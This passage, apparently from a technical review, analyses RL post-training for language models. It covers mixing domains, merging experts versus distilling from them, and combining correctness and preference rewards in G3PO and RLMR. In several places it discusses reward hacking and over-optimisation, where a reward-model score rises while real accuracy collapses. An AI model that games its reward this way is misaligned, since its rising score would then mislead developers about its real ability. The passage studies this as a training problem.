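In another test, Ettinger and colleagues trained an intermediate model separately on chat, instruction following and maths. In each domain, the single-domain run reached a higher training reward than the mixed run. They suggest that mixing may reduce over-optimisation and some reward hacking, which would explain why the mixed run's lower training reward did not lead to lower benchmark scores.

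A simpler explanation is that the mixed model was trained on fewer prompts from each domain. If the batches were the same size, 1,000 steps of mixed training would include about as many maths prompts as 290 steps of maths-only training. Plotting reward against the number of maths prompts instead of steps would help separate the two explanations.

Reward hacking is also unlikely to explain the gap in maths, where a higher reward means that more answers match the reference. The maths-only model might have fitted its training problems more closely, or it could have become better at maths. The plot that supports the benchmark claim covers IFEval and AlpacaEval, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

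The same pattern appeared in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The mixed model improved in every domain, but its training reward was again lower than in the single-domain runs. This time, Ettinger and colleagues describe each domain as under-optimised and suggest using the mixture to study competing objectives. A lower reward can therefore mean either less over-optimisation or too little learning, and the reward curve alone isn't enough to tell which.

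### Chat scores in the finished Instruct models

The finished Instruct models give a less favourable picture. The table shows their scores before and after the mixed stage.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B after | 32B before | 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

The larger model gained nearly 35 points on AIME but lost 10 on AlpacaEval, even though chat made up 29% of its prompts. DPO had just raised its AlpacaEval score from 42.2 to 69.7, so it started with an unusually high chat score. The small advantages from the judge may also have been too weak to maintain that score. Without a matching run that leaves out the chat prompts, we can't tell whether they had no effect or prevented a larger drop.

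The Think models better retained their gains from DPO. In the 7-billion-parameter runs, a model trained with DPO first kept its AlpacaEval advantage during reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning did not raise the score further.

### Ratios in other released models

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, with 55 billion active for each token. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of reinforcement learning on about 15 kinds of task, from maths and software engineering to safety and chat. Before training, NVIDIA measured the model's rewards on the data, then built the mixture and curriculum with a bell-curve method that samples prompts by difficulty.

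Each update used 512 prompts with 16 responses each, for a total of 8,192 responses. If NVIDIA had divided the prompts equally among 15 kinds of task, each kind would have had about 34. NVIDIA found that adding more environments weakened the learning signal for each domain and made the domains harder to balance. It therefore also trained specialist models and used them to teach the main model.

NVIDIA trained one of those specialists on instruction following and on admitting uncertainty, and added RLHF data as a safeguard against what it calls behavioural collapse and overfitting to the training environments. This reasoning matches Ettinger and colleagues' account of the judge, though NVIDIA doesn't report a version trained without the RLHF data.

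MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, changed the share of each type of task during training. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), every stage of reinforcement learning included reasoning, coding, agent and general tasks. Early stages emphasised reasoning and general tasks, and later stages had more coding and agent tasks. MiniMax expected that training on agent tasks alone would cause forgetting, and that training on each domain in a separate stage would weaken skills learned earlier.

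MiniMax's description of the schedule doesn't include percentages. The company also increased the maximum context length and task difficulty from stage to stage, so even a clear improvement would not show that changing the shares had helped. A comparison with a run that kept the shares fixed but made the same changes in length and difficulty would show whether it had.

MiniMax designed its training system to keep quick tasks from crowding out slow ones, which can take hours. The system can use any finished response from the oldest part of the queue, for example the first 30%, but it can't use newer ones until the older tasks have cleared. This keeps the data close to the planned mixture without making every update wait for the slowest task.

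Mistral trained the reasoning versions of its small Ministral 3 models in separate stages (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026, *Ministral 3*). The first stage used GRPO on maths, code and visual reasoning. The second covered general chat, instruction following and open-ended reasoning. There, an AI judge checked each response against a list of criteria for that prompt, and the reward was the fraction of criteria met.

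The Mistral team reports that the second stage improved chat and instruction following while maintaining, and sometimes improving, scores on maths, code and science. That would be a useful example of sequential training without forgetting, but the paper doesn't give scores from before and after the stage. Most of the final reasoning scores are pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds. A model would almost always pass whether it solved a problem 60% or 30% of the time, so pass@16 could miss a large drop in reliability.

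After two stages of reinforcement learning, the Ministral models still weren't good enough at conversation, so Mistral added a final stage of online DPO. In this stage, the model writes two replies and learns from a reward model's preference between them. This clearly improved chat benchmark scores for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve significantly on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.

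JetBrains, which makes programming software, published the exact mixture shares for Mellum 2, a coding assistant with 12 billion parameters. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) lists two mixtures of about 260,000 prompts each.

| Domain | Instruct share | Thinking share |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 22% | 22% |
| Maths | 23% | 28% |
| Agentic tool use | 14% | 12% |
| Instruction following | 19% | 21% |
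| Reasoning puzzles | 13% | 13% |
| Knowledge | 9% | 4% |

The knowledge questions are multiple-choice. Kojic and colleagues kept their share small because they had seen that too many could make the model worse at following instructions. This is interference between two verifiable tasks, but they don't report the size of the effect.

These shares don't help much with balancing maths and open-ended chat, because JetBrains chose only prompts whose answers it considered checkable. It did this to avoid training a reward model that might add noise. The domain labels also overlap. One dataset contains hard maths problems that the model must solve by writing Python, so it could count as either maths or code.

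### Mixtures that teams have compared

Researchers have studied mixtures of supervised data for longer. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned models on maths, code and general conversation in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition* (2023). Mixing helped when data was scarce but could cause conflicts between skills when it was plentiful. The amount of data mattered more than the ratio. Training on one skill after another made the models forget earlier skills, so Dong and colleagues proposed training on the specialised skills first and then mixing a little of that data into the general stage.

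The Tülu 3 team worked more by trial and error in 2024. They built a good data mixture for each skill, combined the mixtures, and then added or removed datasets to improve the skills that lagged.

Ettinger and colleagues used a similar approach for Olmo 3's supervised stage. They fine-tuned an earlier Olmo model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the experiment, adding up to 100,000 examples from another category.

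| Data added to the reasoning examples | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6 | 35.4 | 34.7 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Chat | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
| Instruction following | 74.5 | 25.0 | 33.9 | 34.2 | 70.4 |

Adding chat data doubled the AlpacaEval score and barely changed maths scores. Its effect on code is unclear, since HumanEval fell while MBPP rose. Every run kept the reasoning examples, so the results aren't confounded by a loss of maths training. They support including several kinds of data, but they don't identify a good ratio, because the experiment added examples instead of changing each kind's share of a fixed total.

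For the DPO stage, the team did compare ratios within a fixed budget. For the baseline, they drew 100,000 prompts almost uniformly at random from the available pool. They then removed or increased one domain at a time and used the results to design nine mixtures by hand. These mixtures did better than random sampling, and the team chose the final one from them.

More data from a domain did not always help that domain. When the team added more code prompts, scores on code benchmarks fell. DPO learns from the contrast between a better and a worse response, and the two responses to a code prompt may not differ usefully in coding ability.

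Selecting the best of nine mixtures also exaggerates its advantage. If all nine were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would still be about 1.5 points above the average. Running the chosen mixture and the baseline again would give a fairer comparison.

Scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising. The best mixture for a short run could therefore be wrong for a longer one.

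Vero, a project on visual reasoning, compared four ways of weighting its training tasks. Uniform sampling worked best, with a gain of 5.8 points. The tasks involve reasoning about images, so the result doesn't show that uniform sampling is best for text-only maths and preference-scored chat.

The table separates ratios that developers compared with alternatives from those they only reported.

| Model and stage | Mixture | Evidence for the ratio |
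|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO | Hand-made | Nine mixtures compared with random sampling |
| Vero | Uniform | Four weighting schemes compared |
| Olmo 3, reinforcement learning | Roughly equal for Think, more maths for Instruct | Mixed and single-domain runs compared, but not different ratios |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | All domains together, sampled by difficulty | Reported only |
| MiniMax-M2 | Shares shift towards coding and agent tasks | Reported only |
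| Ministral 3 | Maths, code and visual reasoning, then general prompts | Reported only |
| Mellum 2 | Fixed shares for six domains | Reported, with an observation about multiple-choice data |

Copying another team's mixture is risky even when that team has tested it. Kojic and colleagues at JetBrains tried Olmo 3's data for extending the context window, an earlier training stage in which models learn to handle long documents. With everything else kept the same, adding the data lowered scores on a long-context benchmark by two to three points, whereas the Olmo team had reported gains.

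### The cost of a proper search

Searching for the best ratio would cost roughly $13,400 per run, based on Olmo 3's published running times. One pass through the reinforcement learning data for the 7-billion-parameter Think model took seven days on five machines. With eight graphics processors per machine, that is 6,720 processor-hours, priced here at the $2 per hour that Ettinger and colleagues use in their own cost estimate.

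If a developer varied the shares of four domains in steps of 10%, with at least 10% for each, there would be 84 possible mixtures, and testing each once would cost about $1.1 million. The full 32-billion-parameter Think model, including pretraining, cost an estimated $2.75 million.

A single run of each mixture wouldn't be enough to choose between close competitors. If repeated runs of the same mixture vary by a standard deviation of $s$ points, the difference between the averages of two mixtures with $n$ runs each has a standard error of

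$$s\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}$$

When $s$ is one point, each mixture needs eight runs for a one-point difference to be twice its standard error. That raises the cost of the whole search to about $9 million, and the result may apply only to this model and data.

The number of possible mixtures also grows quickly with the number of domains. With 15 domains and steps of 5%, there are 11,628 mixtures that give every domain at least 5%. A developer with as many environments as NVIDIA could not test them all.

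Developers can save money by searching for the best ratio with smaller models or shorter runs, but that ratio may change with model size and training time. For example, a larger model solves more of the maths problems, so fewer of them still provide a learning signal.

A smaller experiment could compare equal shares with four mixtures that each give extra weight to one domain, with three runs of each mixture. At Olmo 3's costs, these 15 runs would come to about $200,000. If runs vary by one point, the experiment could reliably detect differences of about 1.6 points or more. It would miss finer differences between ratios, but it would detect a loss as large as the larger Instruct model's 10-point drop on AlpacaEval.

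## One mixed run or separate models combined afterwards

A developer who trains on every domain in one run has to choose the mixture ratio in advance, and testing another ratio requires another run. The developer can instead train a separate expert model for each domain and combine the experts afterwards. Each expert can then have its own reward, response length and temperature, and a failed run affects only one expert instead of the whole model. To combine the experts, developers either merge their weights or have a single student model learn from all of them.

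### Merging the weights

Merging works on experts that share a starting point, usually the same fine-tuned model with parameters $\theta_0$.

1. Train a copy of the starting model on each domain, which gives experts with parameters $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$.
2. Subtract the starting parameters from each expert. The difference, $\tau_k=\theta_k-\theta_0$, is called a task vector.
3. Add the task vectors back to the starting model, each with a coefficient: $\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_k \alpha_k\tau_k$.
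4. Test several sets of coefficients and keep the best.

Trying new coefficients requires no training, so searching for good ones takes little compute. The simplest choice is a plain average, which sets every coefficient to $1/K$, but this shrinks each expert's changes. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) merged three experts in *MOPD*. Plain averaging scaled each expert's changes to a third and recovered 33% of the experts' gains. Task arithmetic, which lets the developer choose larger coefficients, recovered 86%.

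Other methods deal with conflicts between the experts' changes. Suppose three experts changed the same parameter by +0.6, +0.4 and −0.1. Averaging gives +0.3. TIES-Merging discards each expert's smallest changes, picks the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign, which gives +0.5. DARE is often used before another method. It randomly deletes a share of each expert's changes and scales up the rest, so if it deletes 80%, it multiplies the remainder by five.

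### Learning from several teachers

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the experts become teachers. Ma and colleagues, from Xiaomi and Peking University, describe the procedure that Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash.

1. Fine-tune a model on all the domains. This is the starting point for the student and for every teacher.
2. Train one teacher per domain with reinforcement learning, then freeze it.
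3. Draw a prompt from the mixture of domains, and let the student write a response.
4. Send the response to the teacher for that domain, which computes the probability it would have given to each token.
5. Make each token more likely if the teacher rated it above the student, and less likely if the teacher rated it below.

The advantage of the token $y_t$ is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

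$$A_t=\log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 40%, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives it 5%, the advantage is −1.39. Because each token has its own advantage, rather than sharing one score across the whole response as in GRPO, a single response per prompt is enough.

This also removes the mismatch in reward units. Teachers trained with a checker and teachers trained with a reward model both produce log-probabilities, so the student's training doesn't use the original scores. The developer still has to choose how many prompts to draw from each domain, and a teacher that differs more from the student will still produce larger updates.

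The teachers need to be closely related to the student. When Ma and colleagues replaced their maths teacher with a much larger and stronger Qwen model, the student's final score on AIME 2026 was 51.6 instead of 65.3, and 51.6 was below its score before distillation. In a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) reports a related difficulty. Its student recovered the skills of a finance teacher trained with reinforcement learning, but struggled with tool-use and medical teachers trained by supervised fine-tuning. The paper's remedy is to merge the teachers' weights first and start distillation from the merged model.

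### Five checkable domains, mixed and separate

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares both ways of combining experts with a mixed run. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million examples. Using only verifiable rewards, they then trained five experts for 400 steps each, on maths, code, science, instruction following and tool use, and one mixed model for 1,000 steps on the pooled prompts.

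The table averages two benchmarks per domain, except for tool use, which has one.

| Domain | Before | Own expert | Mixed run | Distillation | TIES-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.3 | 77.5 | 77.9 |
| Code | 54.0 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 61.1 | 59.3 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 32.8 |
| Instruction following | 59.0 | 75.2 | 77.4 | 76.5 | 73.7 |
| Tool use | 50.1 | 59.1 | 60.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 |

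Across all nine benchmarks, distillation averaged 61.6, the mixed run 61.2 and TIES-Merging 61.0, which is effectively a tie. Plain averaging was well behind at 53.7.

The mixed model beat the expert in every domain except code. If its batches were sampled in proportion to dataset size, it saw about 32,000 maths prompts, compared with 51,000 for the maths expert, so extra training on maths doesn't explain its lead there. It would also have seen only about 28,000 code prompts, compared with 51,000 for the code expert, which could account for its lower code score.

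The single-domain runs also show transfer. Training on maths raised GPQA Diamond from 42.7 to 58.5, a larger gain than training on science produced. Training on instruction following raised AIME 2024 from 56.0 to 67.8, which suggests that some of the benefit is general, such as learning to finish an answer properly. Training on any other domain changed the tool-use score by less than one point. But merging the maths expert into the tool-use expert raised that score from 59.1 to 61.5, so maths training helped once the model had learned to use tools.

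The mixed run took 10,051 GPU hours, while training the five experts took 15,779 and distilling them took another 1,452. The mixed run therefore used 58.3% of the GPU hours needed to train and distill the experts, or 63.7% of those needed to train them and merge their weights. When each expert trained for only 200 steps, which brought the two compute budgets close together, the mixed model scored 4.15 points higher on average.

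The mixed model did much worse on a further test, in which each model judged whether its own answers were correct. When the models could see their full reasoning, the mixed model averaged 58.1, compared with 83.3 for the model before reinforcement learning, 82.3 after weight merging and 81.0 after distillation. It scored only 27.5 on instruction following. The reasoning for these tasks often includes a plan, such as writing exactly three bullet points, and a model that sees the plan may mark a reply with four as correct.

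*To Mix or To Merge* treats this as a sign of interference that doesn't appear in the accuracy scores. But the mixed run was two and a half times as long as any expert's run. Training one expert for 1,000 steps would show whether the decline came from mixing or from longer training.

### A clearer lead for distillation

Ma and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, covering maths, instruction following and software engineering. They measured how much of each expert's gain a combined model kept, where 0 means no better than the fine-tuned starting model and 1 means as good as the expert.

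| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed run | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Sequential training | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on the experts' responses | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Distillation | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Sequential training did worst on maths, which was its second stage. The maths score fell while the model was learning software engineering. This was more forgetting than NVIDIA saw in Nemotron-Cascade.

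Distillation's lead over the mixed run is less certain than it looks from the averages. Nearly two thirds of the average lead comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved eight more of the 500 problems and each model attempted every problem once. The mixed model scored higher on AIME 2025.

Distillation also seems to need far fewer samples in this experiment, if the teachers' training is left out. It reached its best level on instruction following after about 25,000 samples from that domain, while the mixed run needed 150,000 or more. But the instruction-following teacher alone had trained on about 175,000 responses. A second round, with new maths and instruction-following teachers trained from the distilled student, raised the average from 0.94 to 0.99.

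*MMVistaReason* (2026) reports the same ranking for reasoning about images. Distillation beat mixed reinforcement learning overall at both 4 and 9 billion parameters. At each size, the better of the two distilled models matched or exceeded the mixed model on all 15 benchmarks.

### Different domains favour different layouts

*When Domains Interact* tested different training orders on Qwen3-4B-Base and also tried a mixed run. The table includes the best and worst orders by average score.

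| Training | Maths | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain only | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, maths, science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, maths, logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| Mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

Mixing gave the highest average score and did best on science and logic, while the best sequence scored highest on maths. When puzzles replaced logic, mixing again had the highest average, but by only 0.6 points, and again did not score highest on maths. A developer who can't test every order would be safer with the mixture, since the worst sequence averaged almost 16 points less.

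Some of the conflict between maths and science may come from the answer format. The untrained model scored about 10% on the science test, GPQA. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the model must often have failed to give an answer the grader could read. The science training data was all multiple choice, so some of the gain probably came from learning to pick an option. Training on maths afterwards lowered the science score from 38.3% to 25.4%, roughly the level of guessing. In *To Mix or To Merge*, where the model had already seen more than two million science examples during fine-tuning, maths training helped with science.

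Logic and puzzles gained much less from other domains. Training on maths raised the logic score from 21% to 30%, while training on logic raised it to 98%. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the Guru dataset, found a similar divide across six checkable domains. Maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining data, improved readily when the model trained on other domains, but logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly needed their own training data.

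### Why separately learned changes can be added together

Merging should work well if each expert changes different aspects of the model. Zhu and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning runs changed the parameters in almost perpendicular directions, and that the changes were small and sparse. About 20% of parameters moved by more than 0.00001, compared with 93% in supervised fine-tuning. The overall size of the change was about 0.03, compared with 7.4 in supervised fine-tuning. The learning rate for supervised training was about three times as high, but that doesn't explain the gap by itself.

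They then added up the changes from four expert models, for maths, science, logic and code. The table shows the average gain in points over the starting model.

| Method | 1.5-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate experts, each on its own domain | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Sequential reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Sum of the experts' changes | 6.6 | 3.3 |
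| TIES-Merging | 8.0 | 5.1 |
| Sum, then a short further run | 10.7 | 8.0 |

In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the simple sum kept 71% of the experts' gains on the smaller model and about half on the larger one. They emphasise that it kept about 95% of the experts' scores, but the starting models already had 80% and 90% of those scores. The lost gains show that nearly perpendicular changes can still interfere with each other. A brief extra run, using 5% as many samples as the original training, more than made up the loss.

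Adding up the changes from supervised experts went much worse. It left the models 9 and 16 points below where they had started.

The result also depends on the tasks. Zhu and colleagues merged the maths expert with one trained on logic games such as Sudoku and mazes, which also have checkable answers. The merged model scored 4.0 points lower on maths and 6.0 points lower on games than the separate experts.

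### Training experts so that they merge well

Supervised experts can merge badly, as Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*. In their tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, a maths expert scored 84 on MATH-500 and a code expert scored 54. As they gave the code expert more weight in a merge, the maths score dropped from about 85 to below 50, and no ratio gave expert-level results on both skills. They also merged an expert that answered immediately with one that reasoned at length. The merged model mostly behaved like whichever expert had the larger coefficient, regardless of the mode specified in the prompt. Their method can make experts merge better by changing the data that each one learns from.

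Both problems eased when each expert trained on 70% of its own data and 30% of the other's. The full method repeats this in rounds:

1. Train one branch per domain. In the first round, each branch sees only its own data.
2. Merge the branches with many different coefficients and test the results.
3. Use the merge with the best average score as the starting model for the next round.
4. For each domain, find the merge that does best on it without letting the other domains fall below a set level. Use its coefficients to set that branch's next data mixture.

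Step 4 relies on the approximation that merging two branches in a 70–30 ratio gives a model similar to one trained on a 70–30 mixture of their data. Where this holds, a developer can estimate the effect of a mixture ratio by testing a merge, which takes a small fraction of the compute of a training run.

Kim and colleagues report the highest average over maths, code and instruction following on both models they tried, with 70% to 75% of the training used for the single-domain experts. They also reused the 4-billion-parameter model's mixtures and coefficients on a 0.5-billion-parameter model. The smaller model averaged 37.5, compared with 34.1 for an equal merge and 33.4 for training on an equal mixture, but its maths score was the lowest of the three.

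All of this was supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning and no preference data.

### When one of the experts learns from preferences

The comparisons above don't settle whether to train maths and chat together or separately, because almost all of their rewards were checkable. *To Mix or To Merge* took its instruction-following prompts from real conversations, but it rewarded replies for meeting stated constraints, and none of its benchmarks measured the quality of a chat reply.

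A preference-trained expert may be harder to combine with a maths expert. Maths training tends to lower a model's entropy and chat or writing training tends to raise it, so merging the two experts would combine opposing changes. The theory in Zhu and colleagues also limits the interference between tasks $i$ and $j$ to at most $V_iV_j$, where $V$ measures how much the gradients of different responses to the same prompt vary, so the guarantee is weaker when responses vary more. Raising the sampling temperature in maths training increased this variation, and the merged model's maths score peaked at a temperature of about 0.65 before declining. Replies to an open-ended request can differ in many acceptable ways, so $V$ may be larger for chat, which would allow more interference but wouldn't prove that it occurs.

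The little direct evidence on weight merging is discouraging. Omni-Thinker's merged model scored below its starting model on creative writing, even though one of the four merged experts had been trained on writing.

Distillation looks more promising, and developers already use it to combine separately trained models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training one expert for agentic work, with maths, science and code included, and another for alignment, then combining the two through on-policy distillation. NVIDIA reports numbers for a similar case with Nemotron-Cascade 2, its 30-billion-parameter successor to Nemotron-Cascade.

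Yang and colleagues trained that model in stages and put distillation in the middle to recover skills that earlier stages had weakened. After instruction following came a short mixed stage, with 55% multiple-choice science questions, 30% tool use and 15% structured output. The team mixed these tasks because they took similar amounts of time and didn't appear to harm one another. The model then learned from three teachers:

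- **Maths:** the fine-tuned model from before any reinforcement learning, which was already strong at maths.
- **Preferences:** a copy of that model after RLHF.
- **Other checkable tasks:** the best model from the first two stages.

The table compares distillation with ordinary RLHF on the second version of Arena-Hard, starting from the same model.

| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
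|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

The creative-writing scores show that a student can acquire a preference-trained skill from a teacher in a third of the steps, although that count again excludes the teacher's own training. The lead on hard prompts is more difficult to interpret because those prompts include coding and maths problems, so the other two teachers may have contributed. Yang and colleagues also report that distillation raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9 to 92.0, but that run used only maths prompts, so it doesn't show how maths scores change when the student also learns from a preference teacher.

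After distillation, the team ran about 30 steps of RLHF, then stages on long documents, code and software engineering. The IFBench score was 83.1 after the first stage and 82.9 in the finished model, so the preference training did no lasting harm to instruction following.

The finished model also beat Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA built from the same pretrained model, 83.5 to 67.7 on Arena-Hard and 92.4 to 89.1 on AIME 2025. Nano is from the family that NVIDIA trained on many kinds of task at once, but the two models also had different fine-tuning data. The model that Yang and colleagues used in their AIME test was already slightly ahead of Nano when the test began. To compare the layouts fairly, NVIDIA would have to start a mixed run from the same fine-tuned model, use the same prompts and rewards, and count the compute used to train the teachers.

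## Joining a correctness score and a preference score in one objective

In most of the runs so far, each prompt had either a correctness reward or a preference reward. Many requests need both. A patient who asks about a drug wants a correct answer and a clear explanation, and an editor who orders a 500-word story wants a good story that stays within the limit. The developer then has to combine two scores for every response.

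### How a weighted sum can favour a wrong answer

The simplest method adds the correctness score $r^v$ and the preference score $r^p$ with a fixed weight $\alpha$:

$$R = \alpha\, r^v + (1-\alpha)\, r^p$$

Suppose a user asks what three tickets at £15.50 each will cost, and the model writes four replies. The table shows each reply's advantage under GRPO for three values of $\alpha$.

| Reply | Correctness | Preference | α = 0.3 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
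|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and polished | 1 | 0.90 | +1.38 | +1.42 | +1.16 |
| Right but plain | 1 | 0.20 | −0.45 | +0.20 | +0.81 |
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 0.95 | +0.39 | −0.24 | −0.82 |
| Wrong and plain | 0 | 0.30 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.15 |

At a correctness weight of 0.3, training makes the polished wrong reply more likely and the plain right one less likely. The right reply scores higher only when the weight exceeds about 0.43. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) point out in *G3PO* that a weighted sum keeps every right answer above every wrong one only if the correctness weight $\alpha$ exceeds $(1-\alpha)$ times the range of the preference scores. This requires a weight above 0.5 for scores between 0 and 1, and above about 0.91 for a reward model whose scores span ten points.

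Changing the weight may also have less effect than a developer expects. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *GDPO* that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often optimises mainly for the easy one regardless of the weights. Counting the easy reward only after the response had earned the hard one worked better. NVIDIA did this with preference scores in Nemotron-Cascade's instruction-following stage. The paper's main proposal, GDPO, normalises each reward separately before adding them.

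*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tested weighted sums of the checker's and reward model's scores on maths with a 4-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 57.6 with a weight of 0.1 on the checker, 58.7 with 0.5 and 55.9 with 0.9, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone. Adding the reward model in these sums therefore raised accuracy by only 0.4 points at best. The paper's own method, HERO, reached 62.0 by rescaling the reward model's scores into narrow bands, so that right answers earned 0.95 to 1.05 and wrong ones −0.05 to 0.05.

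### G3PO: correctness first, preference among equals

G3PO, a method from researchers at IBM and Dublin City University, uses only the order of the responses. It sorts each group of $G$ responses by correctness, then sorts the right ones and the wrong ones separately by preference score. A response with rank $\rho_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = 2 - (\rho_i - 1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}$$

Responses that tie on both scores each get the average of their ranks. The four ticket replies would get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, regardless of how far apart their preference scores are.

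Pronesti and colleagues took the preference score from a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its ending. In their maths examples, it scored sound steps higher than poorly justified ones, so it measured the quality of the reasoning more than what readers enjoy.

They trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on risk-of-bias assessment, multiple-choice medical questions and competition maths. In risk-of-bias assessment, the model reads a report of a clinical trial and judges how likely a given flaw is to have distorted the trial's results. The table gives average accuracy.

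| Task | Before training | Checker only, GRPO | Preference only, ranked | G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 35.0 | 57.7 | 54.7 | 59.5 |
| Medical questions | 60.0 | 62.7 | – | 65.2 |
| Maths | 28.0 | 37.4 | 37.1 | 42.1 |

The preference-only medical model has no score because its outputs were unreadable or inconclusive. On risk of bias, a specialised method that checks individual steps scored 60.8, slightly better than G3PO.

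On maths, weighted sums averaged 36.0, 37.5 and 39.5 with correctness weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and GDPO averaged 37.6. With preference scores between 0 and 1, a correctness weight of 0.8 sorts the responses in exactly the same order as G3PO. The strict priority of correctness, which Pronesti and colleagues credit for G3PO's lead, therefore can't explain its 2.6-point lead over that weighted sum. This gap must come from the even spacing of G3PO's advantages or from chance, since each maths result comes from a single run. The rise from 36.0 to 39.5 as the weight increased is better evidence for putting correctness first.

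G3PO also fixes only the order of the advantages, not their signs. If one response in eight is right, the three best wrong ones get +1.43, +0.86 and +0.29, so training makes them more likely. With the checker alone, GRPO would give every wrong response −0.38. Conversely, if six of the eight are right, the lowest-ranked right one gets −0.86. Neither problem is unique to G3PO. *CoRPO* (2025) shows a failed response getting a positive advantage under GRPO, and *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can get a negative advantage when other rewards are added to correctness.

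**When every response is wrong,** the process reward model alone determines the update, and the best-scoring wrong response gets the full +2. Such groups are common on hard problems, and learning from them can be useful. When Tao and colleagues gave graded scores to wrong answers, HERO's average accuracy rose from 59.4 to 61.4. But it is also risky. When they trained with a reward model alone on problems whose answers were hard to check, the reward model score kept rising while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% to nearly zero within 150 steps.

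When every response is right, the model learns which ones the process reward model ranks higher, whereas it would learn nothing from GRPO with only a checker. The lowest-ranked right response gets −2 even if it is almost as good as the others.

**A faulty checker** does more damage under G3PO than under a weighted sum. If it rejects a correct answer, G3PO ranks that answer below every answer the checker accepted, however high its preference score. Such errors can be common. Tao and colleagues tested checkers on 250 problems chosen mainly because their answers were difficult to check. One strict program recognised only 10% of correct answers. The best program recognised 68% and accepted no wrong answers.

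A faulty preference model can't cause a wrong answer to rank above a right one, which limits the harm in groups that contain both. Pronesti and colleagues tested this by training for three times the usual length. The process reward model's average score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and responses became almost twice as long, but accuracy fell by only 0.5 points. With an unweighted sum, the score rose from 0.65 to 0.91 and accuracy fell by 1.6 points.

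### RLMR: a penalty that depends on the group

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Tencent method for creative writing with constraints, controls the sign of the advantage instead. Every response that breaks a constraint gets a reward below its group's average, so training makes it less likely. A reward model trained on 200,000 human-labelled examples scores the writing. A second language model lists the constraints in the prompt and checks each one, and a response passes only if it meets them all.

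RLMR subtracts the same penalty $\delta$ from every failing response in a group:

$$\delta \ge \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses, $k$ is the number that fail, $r_{\max}$ is the highest writing score among the failures, and $\gamma$ is how far below the average all the failures must end up.

Suppose three stories score 8, 7 and 4, and only the first breaks the word limit. With $\gamma = 1$, the penalty is $(24 + 3 - 19)/2 = 4$. The first story drops from 8 to 4 and the average becomes 5, so only the second story now has a positive advantage. If the first story had scored 5, the penalty would have been 1. Unlike G3PO, RLMR doesn't always rank a passing response above a failing one. Here the first and third stories get the same advantage, even though the third obeyed the limit.

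If every response fails, $n-k$ is zero and no penalty can put them all below their own average. RLMR discards these groups and draws new prompts. This avoids rewarding the best-written failure, but the model learns nothing about constraints it never satisfies. If every response passes, the writing score alone determines the advantages, although RLMR also discards groups in which all the scores are very high or very low.

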